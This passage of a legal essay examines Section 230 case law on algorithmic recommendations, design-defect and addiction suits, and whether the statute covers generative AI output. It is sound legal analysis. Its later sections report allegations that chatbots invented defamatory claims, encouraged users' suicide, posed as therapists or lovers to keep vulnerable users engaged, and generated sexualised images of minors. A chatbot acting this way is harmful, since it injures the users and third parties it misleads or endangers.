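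Justice Thomas complained the day after *Moody* that platforms claim responsibility for their sites when it brings them constitutional rights but disclaim it when it could bring liability. The complaint has some force as a matter of fairness but is weaker as a reading of the statute. Publishers have always made expressive choices, and if that alone removed their protection, Section 230 would cover only sites that make no choices. This reasoning does not refute Katzmann's argument, which never depended on the First Amendment. He thought a personalised suggestion conveyed something to the user that the underlying post did not.

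The Ninth Circuit faced the question again in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, decided on April 28, 2026. The plaintiffs were Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority in Myanmar, and had been driven from their homes by military and civilian attackers. They alleged that Meta had arranged for Facebook to be preinstalled on phones sold in Myanmar, that it had too few competent moderators there, and that an algorithm it introduced in 2009 promoted hateful posts because people reacted to them. They also alleged that the likes and comments on those posts were "social rewards" that taught users to write more of the same. They sought at least $150 billion.

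The trial judge had dismissed the suit because it was filed too late. Law professor Eric Goldman noted that her ruling never mentioned Section 230, though he thought the facts made a straightforward case for applying it (Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*). The appeals court upheld the dismissal on Section 230 grounds instead. It followed *Dyroff*, the heroin case, in treating recommendations as a way of passing on what others say. It also found that Meta had not materially contributed to the posts, because the plaintiffs did not plausibly allege that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya content differently from other content.

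The plaintiffs cited *Moody* to argue that the algorithm was Meta's own message. The court acknowledged that Section 230 might not apply if that were true, but said it had taken a different view in its precedents. In a footnote, it rejected the argument that Meta was only a distributor, because it had long since abandoned the distinction between publishers and distributors in those precedents.

### Does personalisation matter?

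All three judges in *Doe 1* thought the precedents they were applying had gone too far. Judge Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would have followed *Anderson* and let the suit proceed. She cited two Ninth Circuit decisions as examples of overreach. *Calise v. Meta* (2024) treated Meta's selling and targeting of scam advertisements as publishing. *Doe v. Grindr* (2025) protected a dating app that matched a minor with nearby adult men, and she could not see what matching people by distance had to do with publishing.

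Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the court's opinion, agreed in a separate concurrence that the Ninth Circuit had erred in protecting algorithms, but he thought this was the wrong case in which to correct the error. He was mainly concerned about algorithms tailored to each user's habits, which he considered further from traditional publishing. By his account, Facebook's 2009 algorithm promoted popular posts to everyone. He called it "antediluvian" and suggested waiting for a case about a modern, personalised system, or about a platform that boosted or buried posts according to its own editorial values.

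Berzon thought a recommendation carries a message from the company that makes it, whether it comes from a personalised algorithm, an algorithm that promotes whatever is popular, or a person working by hand. She also disputed Nelson's description of the facts because, according to the complaint, Facebook recommended content based on users' earlier interests.

Berzon's position is easier to reconcile with *Moody*. Personalisation may make an algorithm less like a newspaper editor, as Nelson said, but an algorithm that gives each user exactly what that user seems to want comes close to the kind that *Moody* did not address. The most personalised feed could therefore be the least clearly expressive. Nelson seems to have noticed this difficulty, since he said that a case about a platform's own editorial values would avoid Barrett's doubts. But if every recommendation carries the company's message,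 as Berzon's view implies, it is hard to see why a ranked list of search results would not, a consequence that troubled Kagan in *Gonzalez*.

In May 2026 the plaintiffs asked for en banc review, in which eleven of the circuit's judges could overturn its precedents. Their lawyers called the case "a good vehicle" for settling the scope of Section 230, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. Nelson disagreed on that point. Meta opposed the request in June, arguing that the court's reading did not need to be reconsidered (Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

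On November 3, 2026, a different Ninth Circuit panel still followed the older precedents in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc.* The plaintiff, K.B., alleged that Instagram's algorithms had encouraged connections between sex traffickers and vulnerable people. The panel held that *Dyroff* barred this theory and that *Moody* had not overruled *Dyroff*. As evidence, it quoted Berzon's criticism in *Doe 1* that the court kept reinforcing its broad reading. It cited *Doe 1* as existing authority and gave no sign that the full court had agreed to rehear it. The ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels.

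### Can plaintiffs sue over the design instead?

Many plaintiffs now bring design-defect claims, which allege that a company built its product dangerously. Their model is *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 Ninth Circuit decision. Three young men had died when their car crashed at more than 100 miles an hour. One had been using a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, and their parents alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100. The court let the suit proceed because Snap's duty not to build something that encouraged reckless driving was unrelated to users' posts; Snap could have removed the filter without reading or deleting any messages.

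Few complaints about recommendations fit that model. The Rohingya plaintiffs also called Facebook a defective product, but the court said their injuries depended on what other users had written. Nelson was less sure that Section 230 should bar such claims, but he expected them to fail because a social network may not be a "product" under California law.

The November ruling in K.B.'s case shows that the Ninth Circuit now draws fine distinctions between these claims. Section 230 barred her argument that Instagram should have verified users' ages and identities, because the panel saw this as part of deciding whose content to publish. It also barred her claim that Instagram should have warned users about trafficking in general. But she could pursue her claim that Instagram lacked an adequate tool for reporting traffickers, since Meta could improve the tool without necessarily monitoring what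 people posted. The panel took this reasoning from a 2025 decision about Twitter. The Rohingya plaintiffs similarly complained that Facebook let people post in Burmese but report posts only in English. The court treated that argument as forfeited because they mentioned it once in their opening brief and did not defend it in their reply.

Addiction suits test the distinction on a much larger scale. The plaintiffs say platforms harm young people by encouraging compulsive use, whatever the posts contain. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google in a suit by a young woman who said their platforms had damaged her mental health. In June Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that she was addicted to third-party content, not the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

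Meta's argument has some merit. An endless feed needs posts to hold anyone's attention, whereas the speed filter in *Lemmon* works without anyone else's posts. But if courts adopted the argument as a general rule, it would protect almost any feature that displays content, no matter how the company designed it or what it knew about the effects. A claim about autoplay falls somewhere between *Lemmon* and *Dyroff*, and it is likely to be stronger if the plaintiff can show that the feature does harm regardless of which videos it plays.

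In *California v. Meta*, decided on August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled only on when Meta could appeal. Thousands of suits accused Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap of designing their services to addict young users (KSL's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits*). Meta had appealed before trial against a refusal to dismiss claims under Section 230. A defendant must usually wait for a final judgment to appeal, but courts make an exception for some immunities from suit, because a right not to stand trial is worthless once the trial is over. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is only a defence to liability, so it did not yet have jurisdiction over the appeal (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Meta was about to face trial against four states demanding $1.4 trillion. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*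 (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the ruling allowed about 2,400 suits to go ahead without a decision on what the statute covers.

Critics thought the decision removed much of the law's practical value. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) argued for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that it would make both small and large services pay for long lawsuits before they could win. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) described it as the latest in several years of rulings that had weakened the statute. In *Gonzalez*, Stewart had given an assurance that judges could dismiss most such suits early. They still can, as they did in *Doe 1*, but if a trial judge in the Ninth Circuit wrongly refuses, a platform that doesn't settle will now usually have to go through a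 trial before an appeals court can correct the mistake.

### Did the recommendation cause the harm?

New York's highest court took a different approach in *Patterson v. Meta*. In May 2022 Payton Gendron, who is white, killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo. Survivors and relatives of the dead sued the companies whose services he had used, alleging that the platforms were built to promote extreme content and compulsive use, and had helped to radicalise him. The trial court refused to dismiss the suits. The Appellate Division, Fourth Department, reversed that decision in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), which treated recommendations as protected under both Section 230 and the First Amendment.

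On November 23, 2026, the Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal by four votes to three (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, Associated Press). The court relied on Section 230 only for Discord, 4chan, Amazon and its streaming service Twitch. The plaintiffs had argued that Section 230 did not protect these services because they had addictive features, but had never said what the features were.

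The court held that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged proximate cause against Meta, Google and Reddit, meaning a connection between conduct and harm close enough for the law to assign responsibility. It did not decide what Section 230 covers for these defendants. In an unsigned opinion, the court found Gendron's acts "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain" (quoted at length in Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). A footnote limited this holding to cases in which addictive features harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs, so a teenager who sues over her own addiction would not face the same obstacle.

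Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the fourth vote. She agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged addictive design, but thought Gendron's long planning and extreme violence made the link to that design too remote. She knew of no court that had held provocative content to be the proximate cause of a violent crime. She also doubted that New York's existing test for Section 230, which asks whether a site performed a traditional editorial function, is of much use in assessing modern platforms. The dissenters, Judge Jenny Rivera and two colleagues, would have let the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit proceed. They pointed to Gendron's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict". Four of the seven judges were therefore unwilling to assume that Section 230 covers every claim of this kind, though no majority opinion states this.

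The result resembles *Gonzalez*, in which the Supreme Court also avoided Section 230 by finding a weakness in the underlying claim. But the Buffalo plaintiffs had a stronger factual link than the Gonzalez family, whose complaint seems not to have tied any recommendation to the attackers. Gendron had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online and, Peltz reported, later admitted in court that he had believed them and acted out of hatred. If those facts do not establish proximate cause, few plaintiffs injured by a radicalised stranger will be able to establish it in New York, however courts interpret Section 230.

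Research gives only limited support to the idea that YouTube's recommendations radicalise ordinary viewers. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues tracked the browsing of American volunteers and reported in *Science Advances* in 2023 that people who did not already subscribe to extremist channels were rarely recommended them. Haroon and colleagues used automated accounts and reported in *PNAS* the same year that videos from conspiracist, far-right and similar channels were recommended more often as an account followed more recommendations, but never made up more than about 2.5 per cent of the total. Neither study examined ISIS videos or measured whether anyone turned to violence.

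### Back at the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to resolve the disagreement. It refused to hear *Force v. Facebook* in 2020, before it took *Gonzalez*. In July 2024 it refused to hear *Doe v. Snap*, brought for a student whose teacher had used Snapchat to groom him. Thomas's complaint about platforms wanting it both ways comes from his dissent from that refusal, which only Gorsuch joined. In 2025 the Court also refused *M.P. v. Meta* and *Doe v. Grindr*, although by then the Third and Fourth Circuits clearly disagreed about recommendations. A refusal sets no precedent and does not endorse the ruling below.

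Nevada's attorney general sued Meta for allegedly designing its services to addict young users, and the state's courts allowed the claims to proceed. In August 2026, Meta asked the Supreme Court to hold that Section 230 and the First Amendment bar such suits, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026). The petition would let the Court consider how the two protections fit together. Its procedural weakness is that the Court ordinarily reviews only final judgments from state courts, and the Nevada claims have not yet reached one.

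## What the arguments mean for chatbots and generative AI

ChatGPT had been public for less than three months when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez*. Justice Gorsuch used the example of generative AI, software that produces new text or images on request, to test the Ninth Circuit's view of neutral tools. "Artificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today," he told Schnapper, according to the Court's transcript. He said this would be "content that goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and therefore not protected.

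At oral argument, Gorsuch said that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content, but he then said "let's assume that's right" and asked what would follow for YouTube. The Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots aren’t protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says* presented the remark as his view of the law. It was not a ruling, and the Court's three-page opinion did not mention AI.

His wording also leaves room for dispute. "Digest" is one of the verbs in the statute's definition of an access software provider, and much of what an AI search tool does is digest web pages. It is easier to argue that a poem written on request goes beyond digesting existing content.

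### Who composed the answer?

Senator Wyden and former Representative Cox, who wrote Section 230, had supported Google in *Gonzalez*. Within a month of the argument, they said the law would not protect chatbots, Lima reported in the Washington Post article *AI chatbots won't enjoy tech's legal shield, Section 230 authors say*. When ChatGPT creates unlawful content, Cox said, Section 230 "will not be a defense". Their opinion does not bind a court, and they gave it 27 years after the law passed, but it is consistent with their position on YouTube that whoever creates content should answer for it.

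The law professor Eugene Volokh reached the same result from the statute's definition of an information content provider. He wrote that a chatbot's output "is composed by the programs themselves", a phrase quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) reported his practical argument that someone libelled in a Facebook post can at least sue the person who wrote it, while someone libelled by a chatbot would have nobody to sue if its owner were immune.

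Jess Miers, an internet speech lawyer, made the best-known case for Section 230 protection in March 2023. She argued that ChatGPT "is entirely driven by third-party input" because users write the prompts, other people wrote the text it learned from, and an algorithm predicts a response from both. Courts might compare this to autocomplete, according to the Congressional Research Service. Two federal trial courts have protected search engines that suggested damaging search terms alongside a plaintiff's name, reasoning that the suggestions showed only that other people had connected the terms with the name. ChatGPT could also count as a neutral tool, since the same process produces lawful and unlawful answers.

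Miers's argument has a difficulty because a party responsible only "in part" for content still counts as an information content provider. A user who asks who a man is has contributed a question, but that doesn't make the user the author of a false answer. The argument from training data has a similar problem. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by Chatbot* noted Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words they have met before, and they are still liable for libel. The autocomplete cases help only when the output reflects a connection that other people really made.

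Miers has a stronger case when the user seeks a harmful answer. She told Reason that it is "hard to justify holding companies liable" if they took reasonable precautions and the user deliberately got around them. Professor Goldman has suggested that the law might come to treat the user and the model as co-creators, though he saw no clear precedent for that. Miers now expects generative AI will eventually need its own kind of immunity, which suggests some doubt about how well Section 230, written in 1996, fits it.

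Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, took a position between these two. They argued that AI should not be "categorically immune" and that protection depends on how each system works. They described a spectrum from a "retrieval search engine", which Section 230 is more likely to cover, to a "creative engine", which it is less likely to cover. The Congressional Research Service also expected results to vary, even between two uses of the same product.

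### From a list of links to a companion chatbot

These differences are easier to see under the material contribution test, which depends on whether a service helped create what makes the content unlawful. Suppose again that a web page falsely calls a man a shoplifter, and someone types his name into a search engine.

If a search engine returns a list of links or shows a line copied from a page, Section 230 protects it from liability for an accusation on that page, as even the Gonzalez family's lawyer accepted. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a federal appeals court had also protected text that Google had automatically edited. A man complained that a Google search result wrongly suggested he had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. Google had removed spaces and changed the font, but the court held that these edits had not materially contributed to the alleged libel.

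The hardest case is an AI summary that repeats, in new words, the page's claim that the man is a shoplifter. The search company can argue that the sentence is unlawful only because of the accusation, which came from the page. It can add that Section 230 refers to "information" provided by another, which may cover more than exact wording. On the other side, the common law treats a person who repeats a libel as a publisher of it, and the company's software wrote the new sentence.

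According to Tech Policy Press' *Gonzalez v. Google Oral Argument*, Stewart said YouTube could be liable if it added a blurb stating that a video "shows that John Smith is a murderer", because the blurb would repeat the libel. Blatt accepted that a site speaks for itself once it is "adopting the content as its own". Under her test, it might matter whether a chatbot's summary of a web page attributed a claim to the page or stated it as fact. Stewart's answer seems to leave less room for that distinction, since his example blurb described what the video showed.

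If the page says only that the man was once questioned in a shop, and the summary says he was convicted of theft, the company's position is much weaker because the false part did not come from the page. The Congressional Research Service thought a court could treat an invented claim as entirely new information created by the provider. It added that a company might lose protection even when its software only assembles facts from the training data, if the result appears nowhere else online. It compared that situation to *FTC v. Accusearch*, in which a website lost protection because it had paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records. The comparison isn't perfect, because Accusearch sought out unlawful material, while an AI company usually wants accurate answers. But the material contribution test does not obviously require intent.

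A companion chatbot's reply encouraging a user to harm himself is even less like a search result. The user may have brought up the subject, and another user may have designed the character, but neither wrote the reply. The complaint may concern how the company built a character that imitates affection and keeps a vulnerable person talking, which need not involve any web page.

Under Volokh's reasoning, Section 230 protects a copied snippet but not an AI summary, because the software composes the summary itself. Under the material contribution test, it probably protects a summary that repeats a false claim, but not one that invents the claim. Miers's 2023 argument could extend protection to everything up to and including the companion chatbot, if a court accepts that prompts and training data are the source of what the chatbot wrote. That is probably more than the statute's phrase "in whole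 or in part" allows.

### What defendants have argued in court

Defendants in most of the leading suits have relied on defences other than Section 230. *Walters v. OpenAI* began in June 2023, after ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that this was false and did not publish it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds, and Section 230 played no part in the ruling. The court held that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what he already knew, and that Walters had shown neither fault nor damages.

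Google lost at an earlier stage in *Starbuck v. Google*. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleged that Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, had made false statements about him, including that he was a child rapist. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit. She thought it opened "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion on established defamation precedents, according to Claims Journal (2026). She also let Starbuck proceed with his theory that Google had deliberately biased the model against him, although his source for this was the chatbot. That is weak evidence, since chatbots can also invent facts about their own design.

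Two other suits concern summaries that allegedly overstate their sources. The Securities and Exchange Commission accused the entrepreneur Sergii Grybniak of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he broke the rules on registering the sale but left the fraud allegations for trial, and he then settled without admitting them. He alleges that Google's AI and X's chatbot, Grok, generated false statements that a federal court ruling had established fraud or deception, and continued to do so after he told the companies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits, Though Alleging Mischaracterization* (2026) counted these as the eighth and ninth libel suits over AI output in US courts. Under the material contribution test, Grybniak can argue that the software added the false part of the statements, the claim that a court ruling had established fraud or deception.

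A court in Munich has ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams by confusing them with other companies. According to Techdirt, the court issued a temporary injunction and treated the summaries as Google's own content because they made connections that none of the linked pages contained. Google argued that users knew not to trust AI blindly. A similar point had helped OpenAI in *Walters*, but the German judges rejected it. Volokh commented in *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI* that US law could lead to the same distinction, leaving Google potentially liable for its AI but not for its ordinary search results.

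The suits over self-harm have relied on product design and negligence claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that Character.AI had programmed its chatbots to pose as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). Futurism reported that the defendants based their motion to dismiss mainly on the First Amendment, and Fortune (2025) noted that Character.AI had not claimed Section 230 protection. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed and declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her decision.

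*Raine v. OpenAI* is an exception to this pattern. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California state court that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied causing his death, said he had misused the product in breach of its terms, and listed Section 230 among its defences. Listing a defence takes little effort and keeps it available, so this does not show that OpenAI expects to win on it.

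One reason to prefer the First Amendment to Section 230 is that the two defences can conflict. A company that describes a chatbot's answers as its own expression makes it harder to argue that someone else provided them, which is how TikTok lost in *Anderson*. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) bases its case partly on the editorial choices companies make in training a model and partly on the public's right to receive information "regardless of source". The second argument relies on the rights of users, so the company does not have to call itself the speaker. Neither argument would protect a company completely, because the First Amendment limits libel suits but does not abolish them.

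Some trial judges have ruled on Section 230 and generative AI, though only in cases about social media platforms. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* described a split within the federal trial court for Northern California. In *Ryan v. X* (2024), the court held that a platform does not lose protection by using AI to moderate posts. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), it accepted that Section 230 might not cover advertisements that Meta's own AI tools had helped create.

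*Bouck*, decided in March 2026, comes closest to answering the question about chatbots. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, thought it could make platforms that offer such tools easier to sue, since a plaintiff might treat the platform as the creator of a false advertisement without proving that it knew what the advertiser was doing. But the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) emphasized that the ruling does not bind other courts. According to the Daily Journal article, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI's output as of February 2026. By July, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) described judges as increasingly reluctant to apply the law to generative AI when ruling on initial motions to dismiss.

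The suits over Grok's sexualised images could test the argument about users more directly. Three Tennessee teenagers allege that Grok turned their photographs into child sexual abuse material (Miller's *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026)). A user may have supplied the photograph and asked for exactly what the software produced. The user would then be responsible, but the company may be partly responsible too, because its software made the image. In a related class action, Grok's owner, xAI, has asked to move the case to Texas and pause proceedings in the meantime (KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026)).

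### Winning without Section 230

An AI company without Section 230 would still have the defences that decided *Taamneh* and *Patterson*. Suppose a chatbot tells a man how to make a bomb, and he bombs a café. If the victims' families sued under JASTA, as the Gonzalez family did, they would have to show that the company consciously took part in his crime. Offering the same chatbot to everyone, or knowing in general that criminals use it, would not be enough.

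The families would have some advantages over the plaintiffs in *Taamneh*. A record of the conversation could tie the chatbot's help to this particular attack, which the earlier complaint failed to do for the platforms' help. It would also be harder to say that the company had "stood back and watched" while its software wrote the instructions. The main obstacle would probably be showing that the company knew. A model can process a man's plans without anyone at the company learning of them, and it is unclear whether a court would treat that as the company's knowledge. The claim would be much stronger if employees had reviewed the conversation and done nothing.

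Negligence and product claims do not require conscious participation in a crime, but they require proximate cause. The Buffalo plaintiffs failed to establish it because of the gunman's own acts. Families suing over the café attack could lose for the same reason, although specific bomb-making instructions are more closely connected to an attack than a feed of racist posts is.

When a chatbot harms its own user, the user's claim avoids part of this problem because no other person's crime comes between the product and the injury. The company also deals with that user and can more easily foresee the danger. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court in *Garcia* found it plausible that the defendants owed a duty of care because of the foreseeable risks of a chatbot that imitates a person. The claim resembles *Lemmon*, the Snapchat speed-filter case, in which the danger came from the company's own design.

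Direct users still have to prove that the chatbot caused their injury. Courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, though they make exceptions. In *Raine*, OpenAI also shifts responsibility to the user by arguing misuse. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a suit in which a Florida pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He will presumably have to show that he relied on the advice and that earlier treatment would have helped.

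Libel plaintiffs are usually outsiders to the conversation, but they don't face the café families' difficulty either, because the false statement is about them and harms them when someone reads and believes it. More often, they have the problem Walters had, which was that the only known reader did not believe the statement.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the question by amending the statute. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed protection against any claim that "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by a service. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the word "use" extends the bill well beyond chatbots. Under that wording, a platform might lose protection for a user's post because it had used AI to moderate the post, the opposite of the result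 in *Ryan v. X*. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Richard Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. Developers might still be able to use Section 230 as a defence, however. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2023 that courts might apply Section 230 to a law of this kind unless Congress wrote in an exception.

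Durbin and Senator Lindsey Graham have also proposed a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. They hope the deadline would force Congress to agree on a replacement. Repeal would end the dispute over whether Section 230 covers AI output, but it would also remove the protection for hosting users' posts. Both this bill and the AI LEAD Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

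Other proposals would give AI companies more protection. ITIF's *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023), from a technology policy think tank, urged Congress to extend Section 230 to AI-generated content, arguing that lawsuits would otherwise stifle innovation. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* suggested a compromise for libel, in which a company would become liable only if several conditions were met, including real harm to the victim and a failure to act within a reasonable time after receiving detailed notice of the false output. Grybniak might meet the notice condition, since he says he warned both companies, but someone who lost a job before discovering what a chatbot had said about him might not.
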